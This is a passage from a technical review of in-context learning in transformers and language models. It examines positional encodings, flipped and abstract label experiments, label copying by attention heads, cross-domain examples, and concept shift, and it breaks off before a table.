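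This success depended on the researchers' choice of fitting method. They knew that the test would change the scale of the coefficients, and ridge regression handles that change automatically. It isn't guaranteed to work if the inputs move to an unfamiliar region, where the learned features may be wrong. Someone facing an unknown task usually can't choose the right method in advance.

### Longer prompts and positional encodings

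One failure has a fairly specific architectural cause. Zhang and colleagues found that the error of GPT-2-style models spiked unexpectedly when prompts were longer than those in training. More examples should make a linear rule easier to fit, so the task itself can't be causing the spikes.

Liu and colleagues suspect that the limit comes from the positional encodings, the vectors that represent each token's position in the prompt. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for every position. If no training prompt reaches position 60, training never adjusts the vector for that position. They note that a widely used implementation of GPT-2 adds these vectors by default, so researchers may include them unintentionally.

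They tested the idea by training models on prompts of up to 44 examples and testing them on up to 100. With the standard encodings, the models' estimates of their own uncertainty became much worse beyond 44 examples. Without encodings, the estimates stayed close to the Bayesian ones. Removing the encodings worked less well when the test prompts were shorter than the training prompts. A model trained only on prompts of 45 or more examples still did poorly with fewer than 20.

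Liu and colleagues also found a remedy that keeps the encodings. They shifted the position numbers in each training prompt by a random amount, so that short prompts sometimes used the encodings of later positions. Performance at those positions improved significantly, although the model had never seen a prompt long enough to reach them. Changing either the architecture or the training data can therefore reduce this failure.

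Positional encodings may also matter for input shift. In *Positional Information Matters for Invariant In-Context Learning*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2023) propose that a standard transformer is fragile because it can respond to the order of the examples, which is irrelevant in linear regression. They gave every position the same encoding and compared the resulting model with a standard transformer and a set-based network. Their main test, taken from Ahuja and Lopez-Paz, raises the mean of the inputs from 0 to 2 or 4.

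At a mean of 2, the set-based network could no longer learn in context, while the standard transformer stayed closer to least squares on shorter prompts. At a mean of 4, the standard transformer did worse than the set-based network. The transformer with identical encodings outperformed both and remained competitive with least squares and ridge regression. It also did well with added label noise or with the longest training prompt doubled from 50 to 100 examples.

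Since only the encodings differed between the two transformers, this is good evidence that an architectural detail can determine whether a model still works under an input shift. It is weaker evidence for Chen and colleagues' explanation. The set-based network ignores order completely and still failed at a mean of 2, so ignoring order can't be enough. Naim and colleagues' set-based network, which also ignores order, did no better than a transformer when the coefficients grew. The encodings may instead interfere with unusually large inputs in some way unrelated to order.

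Positional encodings do not always prevent generalisation either. Goddard and colleagues' transformers used learned encodings and still generalised to the part of the sphere left out of training once the training region was wide enough.

### What would separate the two explanations?

Most of the evidence comes from holding either the data or the architecture fixed and changing the other. For larger coefficients, the standard transformer succeeded when it was trained on wider data, and a model with built-in ridge regression succeeded without that data. Neither the data nor the architecture is therefore the sole cause of the failure. It occurs when the training data doesn't determine the answer and the architecture is biased towards a wrong one, as Ahuja and Lopez-Paz's lemma would lead us to expect.

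How much each contributes can still differ from one shift to another. Measuring this would take experiments that train every architecture on every dataset. Goddard and colleagues came close when they repeated their test at three depths. The threshold didn't change, which suggests that adding layers can't replace missing data, but the three models had the same basic design. It would be more informative to repeat the test with a model whose predictions reverse whenever the labels do. If such a model handled new rules well across half of the sphere, its symmetry would make it do equally well on the other half. The gap between 90° and 120° would then measure how much training data the standard transformer needs to make up for lacking that symmetry.

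These comparisons would also need models with similar error on ordinary prompts. Several of Naim and colleagues' interventions, including training on constants and lines separately, raised the error even without a shift. High error under shift is then weak evidence about generalisation, because the model had not learned the basic task well.

Existing tests leave the role of architecture largely open for new function classes, so a different experiment is needed. Wang and colleagues increased the number of linear rules but kept the same kind of transformer. Their linear-plus-quadratic test could be repeated with a single linear attention layer that receives the entries of x and their squares. By Kwon and colleagues' reasoning, this layer should learn to combine the two classes without training on their sums, given long enough prompts. Researchers could then add a growing share of sums to the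 full transformer's training data. If a small share were enough for it to combine the classes, missing data would be the better explanation for its earlier failure. If it still fit only one class while the simpler layer combined them, its ability to select between classes would be the more likely cause.

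## Do language models learn unfamiliar input-label mappings from a prompt?

*The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) distinguishes between learning a new task from the prompt and recovering one learned in training. A correct answer rarely shows which of these a language model has done, because nobody can list the rules in its training text, and a rule that looks new to a researcher may have appeared there in another form.

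To get around this, researchers usually keep a familiar task and change its labels. The inputs remain ordinary text, so the mapping shifts with little or no input shift. These are the main designs for a task such as sorting film reviews:

| Design | Labels in the prompt | What the model must do to follow the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | "positive" or "negative" by coin toss | Nothing, since the labels contain no rule |
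| Flipped labels | "negative" for a favourable review | Go against the usual meaning of the labels |
| Abstract labels | "foo" for a favourable review | Learn which string belongs to which class |
| Invented rule | Any label, assigned by an unfamiliar rule | Learn how to sort the inputs |

Labelling a review involves two mappings, one from the review to a class (favourable or unfavourable) and one from the class to a label. Flipped and abstract labels change only the second. There are two ways to pair two classes with two labels, so the examples need to supply only one bit of information, whereas a linear rule with 20 coefficients requires 20 numbers. Success with "foo" and "bar" is therefore much weaker evidence that a model can learn a new rule than it appears.

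### Random labels

Min and colleagues (2022) put random labels in prompts and found that accuracy barely fell. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei et al., 2023) summarises the explanation, which is that examples help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of input and the format. A model that sees film reviews followed by "positive" or "negative" can recognise that the task is sentiment classification even if half of the labels are wrong.

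If a model does about as well with random labels, its high accuracy with correct ones is not evidence, as was commonly inferred, that it learned the mapping from the prompt. But similar accuracy with random labels doesn't show that models can't learn a mapping. Random labels support no alternative rule, so even a model that relied heavily on them would have nothing to replace the usual rule with.

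Removing labels from the prompt can still hurt performance. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit promotion, the language model Mistral did worse with 32 unlabelled examples than with no examples. This fits Min and colleagues' explanation, since a prompt without labels no longer shows which answers are possible.

Pan and colleagues (2023) distinguish recognising a known task, which they call task recognition, from learning a new input-label mapping, which they call task learning. Mao and colleagues' survey makes the same distinction. Pan and colleagues' evidence for task learning, as Wang and colleagues report, was that language models did better than chance when the labels were meaningless.

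### Flipped labels and model size

Wei and colleagues made the examples contradict what the model already knew by flipping a growing share of the labels in each prompt, from none to all. They used six two-class tasks, including sentiment analysis and hate speech detection, with 16 examples per class in each prompt and 100 queries per task. They scored the answers against the usual labels, so a model that follows the flipped examples gets a low score. A model with 90% accuracy on correct labels would fall to 10% if it reversed every answer.

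The flipped labels had little effect on small models. Even the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy fell only to about chance, so the examples cancelled the labels' usual meaning without reversing it. Later and larger models fell below chance. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, dropped from 90.3% to 22.5%. If it always answered with one of the two labels, it followed the flipped examples on 77.5% of queries. The accuracy of PaLM, a Google model, fell as low as 31%.

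Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability to override the labels' usual meaning emerges with scale. PaLM provides the cleanest evidence, because its versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters were trained on the same data with the same procedure. OpenAI had not published the sizes of some of its models, so the researchers assumed that models with later names in each series were larger.

Language models find it harder to follow labels that contradict their usual meaning than labels that have no usual meaning. When Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", large models lost little accuracy and small models lost more. Small models still scored above chance on several tasks, including sentiment. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored near chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters and well above chance at 540 billion. The largest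 Codex model, trained for code, scored above 80% on this task, while two smaller versions scored near chance.

These jumps may depend more on the difficulty of the judgement than on the labels. A model that can't reliably classify whether one sentence follows from another will fail with any labels, and is less likely to infer what "foo" means from the examples. That would explain why small models learned abstract labels for sentiment, which is easier to judge.

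Kossen and colleagues (2024) accept that models use the labels in a prompt but argue that training limits how much those labels can change the models' predictions. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, quotes their conclusion that relationships from training "have a lasting effect that cannot be surmounted by in-context observations". The result for text-davinci-002 is compatible with this conclusion. Even with 32 flipped examples in the prompt, its accuracy stayed above the 9.7% that perfect flipping would have produced, so it kept some of its original preference.

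### Repeats on newer models

Krishna Kumar repeated the flipped-label test on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, using up to eight examples. His answer to whether a prompt can override the meaning of labels is "decisively no", but his main measure can't support this. It counts answers that match both the correct label and its flipped version, which is impossible, so even a model that flipped every label perfectly would score zero.

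The share of answers that match the flipped label is more informative. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with eight flipped examples.

| Task | Classes | Usual label, no examples | Usual label, flipped examples | Flipped label, flipped examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | 2 | 90.4% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 2 | 92.4% | 48.4% | 51.6% |
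| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 2 | 40.6% | 71.6% | 28.4% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 3 | 60.9% | 58.9% | 27.0% |
| News topics (AG News) | 4 | 76.0% | 43.9% | 20.8% |

On film reviews, the model's accuracy ended up close to chance, much as GPT-3's had. The flipped examples had a large effect but didn't teach the model the reverse mapping. On duplicate questions, they made the model more accurate when measured against the usual labels. It may have used the examples to identify the task while ignoring how they paired inputs with labels, which Pan and colleagues call task recognition.

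The test made flipping difficult because its prompt began with an instruction to classify reviews as positive or negative, which contradicted the examples. Eight examples may also have been too few, since accuracy on reviews fell by 5 to 10 points after one flipped example and by more than 40 after eight, with no sign of leveling off.

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) tested Qwen3 base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, using prompts with 12 examples and no instruction. The examples covered four distinctions: animals or food, English or Spanish, question or statement, and good or bad sentiment. They measured the margin, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability the model assigns to the label that fits the examples to the probability it assigns to the other label. When the labels are flipped, a negative margin means that the model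 assigns a higher probability to the usual label than to the flipped one.

Each prompt appeared once with the usual labels and once with the labels swapped. Half the sum of the two margins is the part of the margin that follows the examples, and half the difference is the part that follows the meaning of the words.

| Parameters | Margin, usual labels | Margin, flipped labels | Part from the examples | Part from word meaning |
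|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

At 8 billion parameters, a margin of 1.05 means the model favours the flipped label by a factor of about 2.9. With the usual labels, it favours the right one by a factor of more than 800. Larger models gave more weight to both the examples and the words' meaning, but the weight on the examples grew faster.

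These figures suggest that the ability to follow flipped labels can develop gradually. Accuracy drops below 50% once the examples outweigh the words' meaning on most queries, so a gradual change in that balance can look like a new ability. Gao and Gao's data can't establish that the same happened in PaLM, because they cover one family of fairly small models and the margin at 1.7 billion parameters is not clearly different from zero.

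The effect of instruction tuning, further training on tasks phrased as instructions, is less consistent. Wei and colleagues found that it made PaLM better at using abstract labels but worse at following flipped ones. Even with all labels flipped, the tuned models' accuracy, scored against the usual labels, did not fall below chance. Gao and Gao found that both parts of the margin were about 2.5 times as large in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B as in the base model, with their ratio unchanged. The training data differed, so neither result necessarily holds for instruction tuning in general.

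Other recent tests are more favourable to small models. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) flipped labels for transformers and for models that replace some or all of their attention with other mechanisms. On tasks about understanding a given context, all of the models improved with flipped examples, and the transformers improved most. But this improvement is weak evidence that a model has learned the flipped mapping, because the study scored answers against the flipped labels. A model that starts by giving the usual labels scores low at first, and even answering at random would raise its score.

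In *Seeing the Unseen*, performance on a two-class task was poor with abstract or inverted labels when the prompt had few examples, but caught up with the original labels with more examples. With several classes, performance with abstract labels never caught up. More classes allow many more pairings with labels (24 for four classes, 2 for two), so the examples have to supply more information.

None of these repeats used a flagship model of 2026. A limited search found no flipped-label, abstract-label or invented-rule test on one, though such a test may exist. The largest model of known size in the repeats has 12 billion parameters, compared with PaLM's 540 billion. The repeats therefore show how today's small open models behave, but not how far the most capable models can override the meaning of a label.

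### A familiar judgement followed by copying

Wang and colleagues argue that success with abstract labels need not involve learning a new task. Consider this prompt:

```
A warm and funny film → foo
Two hours I will never get back → bar
The cast is superb →
```

A model that can already recognise favourable reviews can find the example most like the query and copy its label without learning anything about reviews. Wang and colleagues tested whether training can produce these abilities by building each into a small GPT-2-style transformer.

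The first experiment tested copying alone. Inputs and labels were vectors from a fixed, numbered list. Each input was one of the first five vectors, and its label was the vector s places further down the list, with the same s throughout a prompt. With only five possible inputs, the query soon appears among the examples, so a model can answer by finding that example and copying its label.

Three models were trained, one with s drawn from 50 to 150, one from 50 to 250 and one from 50 to 450. All three did well with s between 50 and 150. With s between 500 and 600, every label was new to every model, and the models trained on more labels did better. The same happened with s between 10 and 20. That range is equally far from all three training ranges, so the gain came from the variety of labels and not from training on values closer to the test.

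The model with the most varied training also had more induction heads, which are attention heads that attend to what followed an earlier occurrence of the current item. A model can therefore copy an unfamiliar label using an operation it learned in training.

Wang and colleagues then had the model compute w·x, as in ordinary linear regression, and judge which 2.5-wide band the result fell in. Each band had its own label vector, and s again determined where the labels started. If s is 500, for example, values of w·x from 2.5 to 5 all receive vector 501. To answer a query, the model must estimate w from the examples, work out the query's band and copy the label of an example in the same band.

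Training on more labels again helped with unseen ones, but not when the researchers replaced the linear rule with a quadratic one. The prompt probably contained the right label, since about 50 examples are enough to include most bands. But the model couldn't match the query to the right examples, because it grouped inputs by a linear rule.

As expected from the earlier experiments, a model trained on linear rules fails on quadratic ones. The new finding is that putting the right answer in the prompt doesn't help if the model can't recognise which example contains it. By analogy, a language model should handle the labels "foo" and "bar" when they stand for a distinction it can already draw, and struggle otherwise.

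Gao and Gao provide direct evidence that language models work this way, which the experiments with small transformers can't provide. They changed parts of the internal activity of three models with three to four billion parameters and measured the effect on the models' answers. In the middle layers, some attention heads add the class of each sentence to the model's representation of the label after that sentence. In the upper layers, other heads compare the query's class with these stored classes and copy the labels that match.

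In Qwen3-4B, replacing one example's sentence with one of the opposite class, while keeping its label, lowered the margin by 2.87. Replacing it with another sentence of the same class changed the margin by only 0.08, so the answer depended on the example's class and hardly at all on its other content. About 60% of the effect of changing the class passed through 20 attention heads that do the matching.

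This closely resembles the process Wang and colleagues proposed. Gao and Gao used only classes that any language model would have learned to distinguish in training, such as English and Spanish. The models learned from the prompt which label went with each class, but there is no sign that they learned a new way to sort sentences. Gao and Gao also tested only short classification prompts, so models may use other methods for other tasks.

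Copying labels from the prompt can also depend on whether any label repeats. In prompts where every label appeared only once, Qwen3-4B answered with one of the labels 10% of the time, and Llama-3.2-3B 67% of the time. An early signal that some label has repeated makes the matching heads more active. One example per class may therefore be too few, regardless of how difficult the rule is.

Models can also copy labels when there is no rule to learn. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) gave models eight descriptions of animals with labels drawn at random from five nonsense strings. Given a description of a dog, four models put between 42% and 67% of their probability on the five strings and less than 0.2% on "dog". So answering with a nonsense string like "foo" shows only that a model has picked up the set of possible answers. To show that it has learned a mapping, a model must choose the right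 string more often than chance.

Liu goes too far in considering the result inconsistent with Bayesian accounts of in-context learning on the grounds that random nonsense should give a Bayesian learner no information. The labels give no information about which string fits a dog, but they are good evidence that the answer will be one of the strings in the prompt, and a Bayesian learner would use that evidence.

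### Choosing a criterion and combining two steps

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a language model can infer from a prompt which familiar property of a sentence the labels represent. They wrote sentences that differ in sentiment, topic and location, such as one about Japanese scientists whose discovery revolutionised renewable energy, and labelled them "RqF", "IwZ" or "SdK". Depending on the prompt, "RqF" meant positive, science or Asia.

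As the number of examples grew, the model's answers increasingly matched the criterion in use. They matched it much better than either alternative, even though the researchers scored each alternative under the assignment of strings that gave it the highest score. An answer counted as correct if it was among the model's five most likely tokens, which is lenient with only three labels, but the same rule applied to every criterion.

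This result with text is similar to Yadlowsky and colleagues' finding that a transformer can choose between function classes it saw in training. It suggests that the model did more than recognise a format, because all three criteria used the same sentences and strings and differed only in how these were paired. But sentiment, topic and location are all familiar ways to sort a sentence, so the test can't show that a model can learn a new one.

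Another test combined two familiar operations: finding a related word and spelling it backwards. In the task that used opposites, for instance, Llama-3-8B would see "hot" paired with "dloc". The other tasks used countries and their capitals, and translations from English into French and German. With up to 128 examples in the prompt, the model was more likely to reverse the query ("toh") than to find the right word and reverse that.

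Wang and colleagues explain that reversing a given word is more common in text than answering a question and reversing the answer, so the model falls back on the more familiar task. This would parallel the transformer that could fit a line or a cosine but not their sum. However, both scores stayed below about 20%, so the model usually produced neither the reversed word nor the reversed answer.

Spelling is also hard for language models because their tokens often cover several letters. A model could infer the rule correctly and still be unable to spell "dloc" without writing out the intermediate steps. A better test would combine two steps that the model can do reliably on their own, and would measure its accuracy on each one separately.

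### Sorting word vectors

In their most direct test of learning a new rule, Wang and colleagues replaced words with embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent tokens. Llama-3-8B looks up each token's embedding, which has 4,096 entries, in a table. The researchers drew embeddings at random from this table and used a random linear rule to assign each of them to one of ten classes, each with its own token as a label. Llama is very unlikely to have encountered this rule in training, so it would have to learn it from the prompt.

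With up to 1,000 examples, Llama's accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected from chance. Its answer was chosen from only the ten labels, so answers outside the list can't explain the failure. Llama did much better in a comparison task that repeated the same ten pairs 20 times, because it could find the query's earlier occurrence and copy the label. Llama-2-7B showed the same pattern.

The raw vectors fed to the language model came from Llama's own embedding table, so each one was the normal representation of a real token. The prompt was equivalent to a long string of random tokens, each followed by a label. Such a string is still an unusual input, so input shift may explain some of the failure that the test would otherwise attribute to the unfamiliar mapping.

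The prompt as a whole was unfamiliar even though each input was familiar, because ordinary text doesn't consist of pairs of unrelated tokens with no punctuation or words to mark which is the input and which is the label. The comparison task shows that Llama can process such a string well enough to copy from it. This doesn't show that Llama could still do the calculations a linear rule requires, because exact repetition is common in text and copying doesn't require information about the entries of a vector.

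A more serious problem is that the rule was hard to infer. It used only the first 30 of the 4,096 entries, and nothing in the prompt indicated which ones mattered. A standard linear fit would have to estimate 4,096 weights per class from at most 1,000 examples. The entries also have no individual meaning that a model would learn to notice from text. A person who saw the corresponding words and labels would find no pattern either.

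Wang and colleagues tried to rule out difficulty as the cause by training a GPT-2-style model on the same kind of task, which it learned well. But the vectors in its task had 20 entries instead of 4,096, so the model didn't have to find a few relevant entries among thousands. The comparison therefore changed both the model's training and the difficulty of the task.

Llama didn't learn this rule from a very long prompt, and its success at copying didn't carry over, but this result can't show that the rule's novelty was the cause. It would help to fit a standard classifier to the same 1,000 examples, which would show how much can be learned from them, and to train a GPT-2-style model on vectors with 4,096 entries. If both did well, novelty would be a much better explanation for Llama's failure.

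### Rules that require more than a relabelling

Wei and colleagues avoided the problem of raw vectors by writing the numbers as text. They gave Codex models points with 16 coordinates, each a whole number from 1 to 1,000, and labelled each point by whether it fell above or below a threshold. The prompt contained 16 examples of each class but did not describe the rule. The largest model was about 69% accurate, 19 percentage points above chance, while smaller models were at most 9 points above chance.

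With only 100 queries, the accuracy of random guessing would vary by about 5 percentage points either way, so the smaller models may have learned little or nothing. The largest model's result is too good to be luck, but it is modest. If the threshold divides the inputs evenly, comparing a query with the average of each class would be right about three quarters of the time. Still, the model had to learn from the prompt how to sort the inputs, so its result is better evidence about learning new rules than success with "foo" and "bar" on film reviews.

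Vacareanu and colleagues (2024) extended the idea from classes to numerical predictions and found that large language models can fit various linear and nonlinear functions from examples in a prompt. Kossen and colleagues found that a model could identify who wrote private messages that were not in its training data. Wang and colleagues think neither result contradicts theirs, because the training text may contain statistical data and other examples of identifying authors, so the models may have succeeded on new instances of a familiar kind of task.

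The argument is reasonable, but it makes the claim hard to test. If any success can be explained by saying the task was of a familiar kind, no result could show that a language model had learned an unfamiliar one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to assess whether large models such as GPT-4 have the same limits as the models they tested.

Invented words allow a more controlled test. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) adapts an experiment in which people learn the meaning of a made-up word such as "wudsy". The objects come in three sizes, three colours and three shapes. The model labels a small set of objects at a time, receives the correct labels after each set, and has to work out a rule such as "blue or small, but not both" over about 75 objects.

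An object's label depends only on the object itself in 34 of the 112 rules. In the other 78, it can also depend on the rest of the set, as in "the only medium-sized object". The table gives accuracy over the last quarter of the objects.

| | Rules about the object alone | Rules that can involve the rest of the set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma-7B | 96.9% | 78.4% |
| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |
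| GPT-2, with fewer objects | 70.3% | 70.9% |

GPT-4 could have achieved most of its 98.7% accuracy by copying earlier labels rather than learning a rule. There are only 27 possible objects. If they are equally common, about 91% of those in the last quarter have appeared earlier with their labels. Copying those labels and guessing the rest would give an accuracy of around 96%. When the label also depends on the rest of the set, an earlier label for the same object may no longer apply, and GPT-4 was only slightly more accurate than GPT-2.

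When asked to state its rule, GPT-4 gave a final rule equivalent to the true one for 44% of the rules about the object alone, a result that copying can't explain as easily. A Bayesian program with built-in logical operations reached 82%. GPT-4's labels agreed with its stated rule 96% of the time, so it did not simply invent the rules afterwards without regard to its answers.

GPT-4's correct rules were often lists of features, such as "green or yellow circle" when the rule was circles that aren't blue. Among the rules that Loo and colleagues show as examples, it missed all three based on "one or the other, but not both". It correctly stated none of the rules that depend on the other objects in the set. GPT-4 seems to have learned some new combinations of familiar features, which goes beyond relabelling a known class. It is an old model, so these results don't show how current models would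 do.

Researchers can also search training text for the tasks they invent. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) did so for tasks in invented languages, including one derived from English with a special word-order rule. Its search of eight corpora found none of the distinctive prompts, answers or word sequences, but did find a paraphrase of one of the roughly 17 instructions that make up another rule. Such a search can rule out a memorised answer, but not the presence of similar rules in different words. This matters because a transformer in the synthetic experiments often needed only a familiar kind of rule.

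## How do the choice and number of examples affect a language model under shift?

In the tests of flipped, abstract and invented labels, the examples and the query came from the same source. Users often can't arrange that. For instance, they may want to classify a complaint about an airline but only have labelled examples of complaints about phones.

This mismatch is query shift. It did little harm to linear self-attention in long prompts because that model uses the examples only to estimate the rule. A language model also uses them to identify the task, the format and the possible answers, so a mismatch could affect it in more ways.

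### Examples from another source

In an early test of extreme mismatch, Min and colleagues (*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, 2022) replaced the inputs of the examples with random sentences from an unrelated collection of text, but kept the format and the set of possible labels. In three of their set-ups, accuracy fell by 3 to 16 percentage points, and in one case the model did worse than with no examples. A model with extra training in in-context learning was an exception.

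The random sentences had nothing to do with their labels, so using them removed the rule linking inputs to labels as well as shifting the inputs. But random labels on ordinary inputs had barely lowered accuracy, so the unfamiliar inputs probably caused most of the loss.

*Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a more realistic test, using six reasoning benchmarks that cover school mathematics, several kinds of logical deduction and law school puzzles. The examples came from one benchmark and the query from another. The table gives the largest changes in accuracy, compared with the same model without examples, for three sizes of Gemma 3, an open model from Google.

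| Parameters | Largest loss (points) | Largest gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 27.6 | 7.0 |
| 12 billion | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| 27 billion | 3.2 | 12.3 |

The choice of examples within a source can matter more than the source itself. The smallest model's accuracy on ProntoQA, a set of artificial deduction problems, fell 27.6 points, from 93.0% to 65.4%, when a keyword search picked the prompt's examples from another benchmark, Logical Deduction. Picking examples from that benchmark by similarity of meaning instead lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points.

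A gain or loss of a few points in these results could easily be noise. Accuracy without examples shouldn't depend on the source of the examples, but for the smallest model on Logical Deduction, it varies between 56.3% and 62.7% from one comparison to another.

Liu and colleagues conclude that models benefit reliably from examples from other domains above a certain size, which they call an "absorption threshold". Their results fit a gradual change at least as well. In one analysis they count models with at least 12 billion parameters among those that benefit from additional examples, but in another they describe the 12-billion-parameter Gemma as unstable.

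They attribute the gains to examples that supply a missing step in the model's reasoning. Their evidence comes from queries that the largest Gemma got wrong without examples and right with them. Without a similar analysis of queries that stayed wrong, we can't tell whether similar reasoning structure caused the gains. Examples also show the model how to set out its answer, which could help even when the reasoning doesn't match.

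The study has a more basic limitation. It compares mismatched examples only with no examples, so it can't show how much a mismatch reduces the gain. Matched examples might have gained much more than 12.3 points. *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) compares matched and mismatched examples for GPT-4V and Gemini, which take images as well as text. Examples from another domain raised accuracy on wildlife photographs, medical scans and other images, and did only slightly less well than examples from the query's own domain. Both domains came from the same dataset, so the examples and the query posed the same classification task, whereas moving between reasoning benchmarks also changes the task.

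Selecting useful examples by hand is difficult when the task changes, and *Towards Effective In-context Cross-domain Knowledge Transfer via Domain-invariant-neurons-based Retrieval* (2026) describes it as unrealistic because the structure of the reasoning varies so widely. In *Self-Demos*, He, Liu and colleagues (2024) have the model write new examples that lie between the available ones and the query. To test this method, they built a set of 1,000 cases, each with three examples of how to use a software tool and a query unlike any of them. The method can help only if the model writes correct examples, so the model must already be able to do much of the task.

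### Moving the query away from the examples

De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, used nine formal tasks so that models could rely less on what they already knew. The tasks included deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even number of zeros, whether a string contains "abcabb", and whether a series of moves leads out of a maze. Four language models, including GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, received up to 100 examples, and each made 1.89 million predictions.

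Once the prompt contained many examples, their order and the proportion of each label made little difference. Even an instruction made of random words worked about as well as a real one. But accuracy fell as the distribution of the queries moved further from the distribution of the examples. The models were most fragile when the prompt asked for intermediate steps, or when an automated procedure had revised the instructions.

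In the study, changing the queries lowered accuracy, while rearranging or rebalancing the examples had little effect. The abstract's description of accuracy as insensitive to the distribution of the examples refers only to the second result, so it does not imply that a mismatch between examples and queries is harmless.

De Wynter concludes from these results that in-context learning is a form of learning, but not a robust one. This conclusion rests on a very demanding standard that requires low error on new inputs, whatever distribution they come from. The standard adapts a definition by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, which requires low error only on new inputs from the same distribution as the learner's examples.

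No learner can meet that requirement in general. Examples that are all short strings, for instance, don't determine the answers for long ones, so failing on long strings would not set in-context learning apart from other methods. Comparing it with those methods is more informative. Standard methods such as decision trees beat the average accuracy of in-context learning on about half of the tasks.

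The study tested models from 2023 and 2024. It left out reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps by default, so its results may not hold for them.

### Can context help a model adapt to a new environment?

*Context is Environment* (Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues, 2024) argues that context can also help a model adapt to shift. An environment is the set of conditions under which someone collected the data, such as a particular hospital or a particular person's handwriting. If the context comes from the same new environment as the query, a model can use it to work out what has changed.

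Each training step draws a sequence of inputs from one environment, and the model learns to predict each label from the current input and the inputs before it. The context contains no labels. When the model later reads a new person's handwriting, the earlier characters can still show how that person forms curves, which helps with the next character.

The theory describes an ideal model trained in this way. Without context, it makes the same predictions as a model trained on the pooled data from all environments. With a long context from a training environment, it approaches the best predictor for that environment if the inputs reveal the features of the environment that matter for the query.

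The result for new environments needs stronger assumptions: there are two classes, the inputs in each follow a Gaussian distribution (possibly after a transformation), and the context is infinitely long. Unlabelled inputs then show where the two clusters are but not which class each belongs to. The method identifies the class of each cluster by comparing the new environment with those in training.

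For example, suppose the two classes are always equally common and equally spread out, and the only training environment had class 0 centred at −1 and class 1 at 1. A new environment has clusters at 2 and 5. If class 0 is at 2, the pair of centres is (2, 5). Its squared distance is 25 from the training pair (−1, 1) and 37 from the reversed pair (1, −1). Because the training pair is closer, the method assigns the cluster at 5 to class 1.

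The method would give the same result however far the clusters moved, as long as class 1 stayed to the right of class 0. If the classes swapped sides, the inputs would look identical, but the method would get almost every label wrong. So unlabelled context can reveal a shift in the inputs, but not a reversal of the rule linking inputs to labels. The theorem also proves only that a suitable method exists, not that training a transformer will produce it.

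Gupta and colleagues tested the approach on images from environments outside the training data. The table compares their model's accuracy with that of standard training on pooled data.

| Test images | Standard training | Their model, no context | Their model, 100 earlier images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters by new writers (FEMNIST) | 79.3% | 78.7% | 87.8% |
| Digits at new angles (Rotated MNIST) | 94.2% | 93.6% | 96.2% |
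| Tissue from a new hospital (Camelyon17) | 68.6% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
| Photographs with new distortions (Tiny ImageNet-C) | 31.8% | 38.3% | 39.2% |

Handwriting provides the best evidence of adaptation, because 100 images from the new writer raised accuracy by 9.1 points. On tissue images, the model already had its full advantage without any context, and adding context slightly lowered its accuracy. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training with context taught the model better features. The transformer architecture alone doesn't explain the advantage, since it reached only 50.1% when they trained it without context.

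All these results come from image classifiers that Gupta and colleagues trained to use context from many environments. For language models, they offer only the illustration that a model will write a different poem about gravity for a teenager than for a physics graduate. Their experiments are a good reason to take examples from the query's source where possible, but they don't show that a language model without this training can adapt to any new source in a prompt.

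### Do more examples help?

As context windows grew, researchers could put hundreds of examples in a prompt instead of a handful. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) found that longer contexts usually helped but that performance fell on some tasks, such as the mathematics benchmark MATH, according to Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2025) in *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*. De Wynter points out that Agarwal and colleagues' main results came from a single model.

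Later evidence also suggests that a few examples are often not enough. On de Wynter's formal tasks, average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 examples. GPT-4V and Gemini gained from additional examples even when these came from another domain. In the cross-domain reasoning tests, the largest Gemma kept improving with more examples, at least for pairs of benchmarks where examples helped at all. The smaller Gemma models sometimes got worse.

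A language model's ability to use many examples may depend on its training. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) reports that language models struggle to learn from many examples on standard machine-learning tasks. After a model was trained further on synthetic tasks with up to 1,024 examples each, its accuracy rose steadily as the number of examples increased from 8 to 1,024.

More examples can also weaken associations a model learned in training, as they did when researchers flipped the labels of film reviews. Those tests used at most 32 examples, so they don't show whether hundreds would remove the associations.

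### When the examples teach the wrong rule

More examples help a model estimate the rule that the examples follow. If the query follows a different rule, a better estimate can make the answer worse. Nguyen and colleagues call this change of rule "concept shift" and analyse it for ridge regression, treating the examples as training data. Unlike the mapping shifts considered so far, concept shift occurs within the prompt, between the examples and the query.

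A rule with one coefficient is enough to see the effect. Suppose that every input is 1 or −1 and the examples follow y = 4x, with label noise of variance 16. The ridge penalty is the best one for predicting new labels under the examples' own rule. With n examples, the estimated slope is on average 4s, where s = n/(n + 1). It starts at 0 and approaches 4. If the query follows y = qx, the average squared error, leaving out noise in the query's label, is

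q² + s(16 − 8q)

The table gives this error for four values of q.

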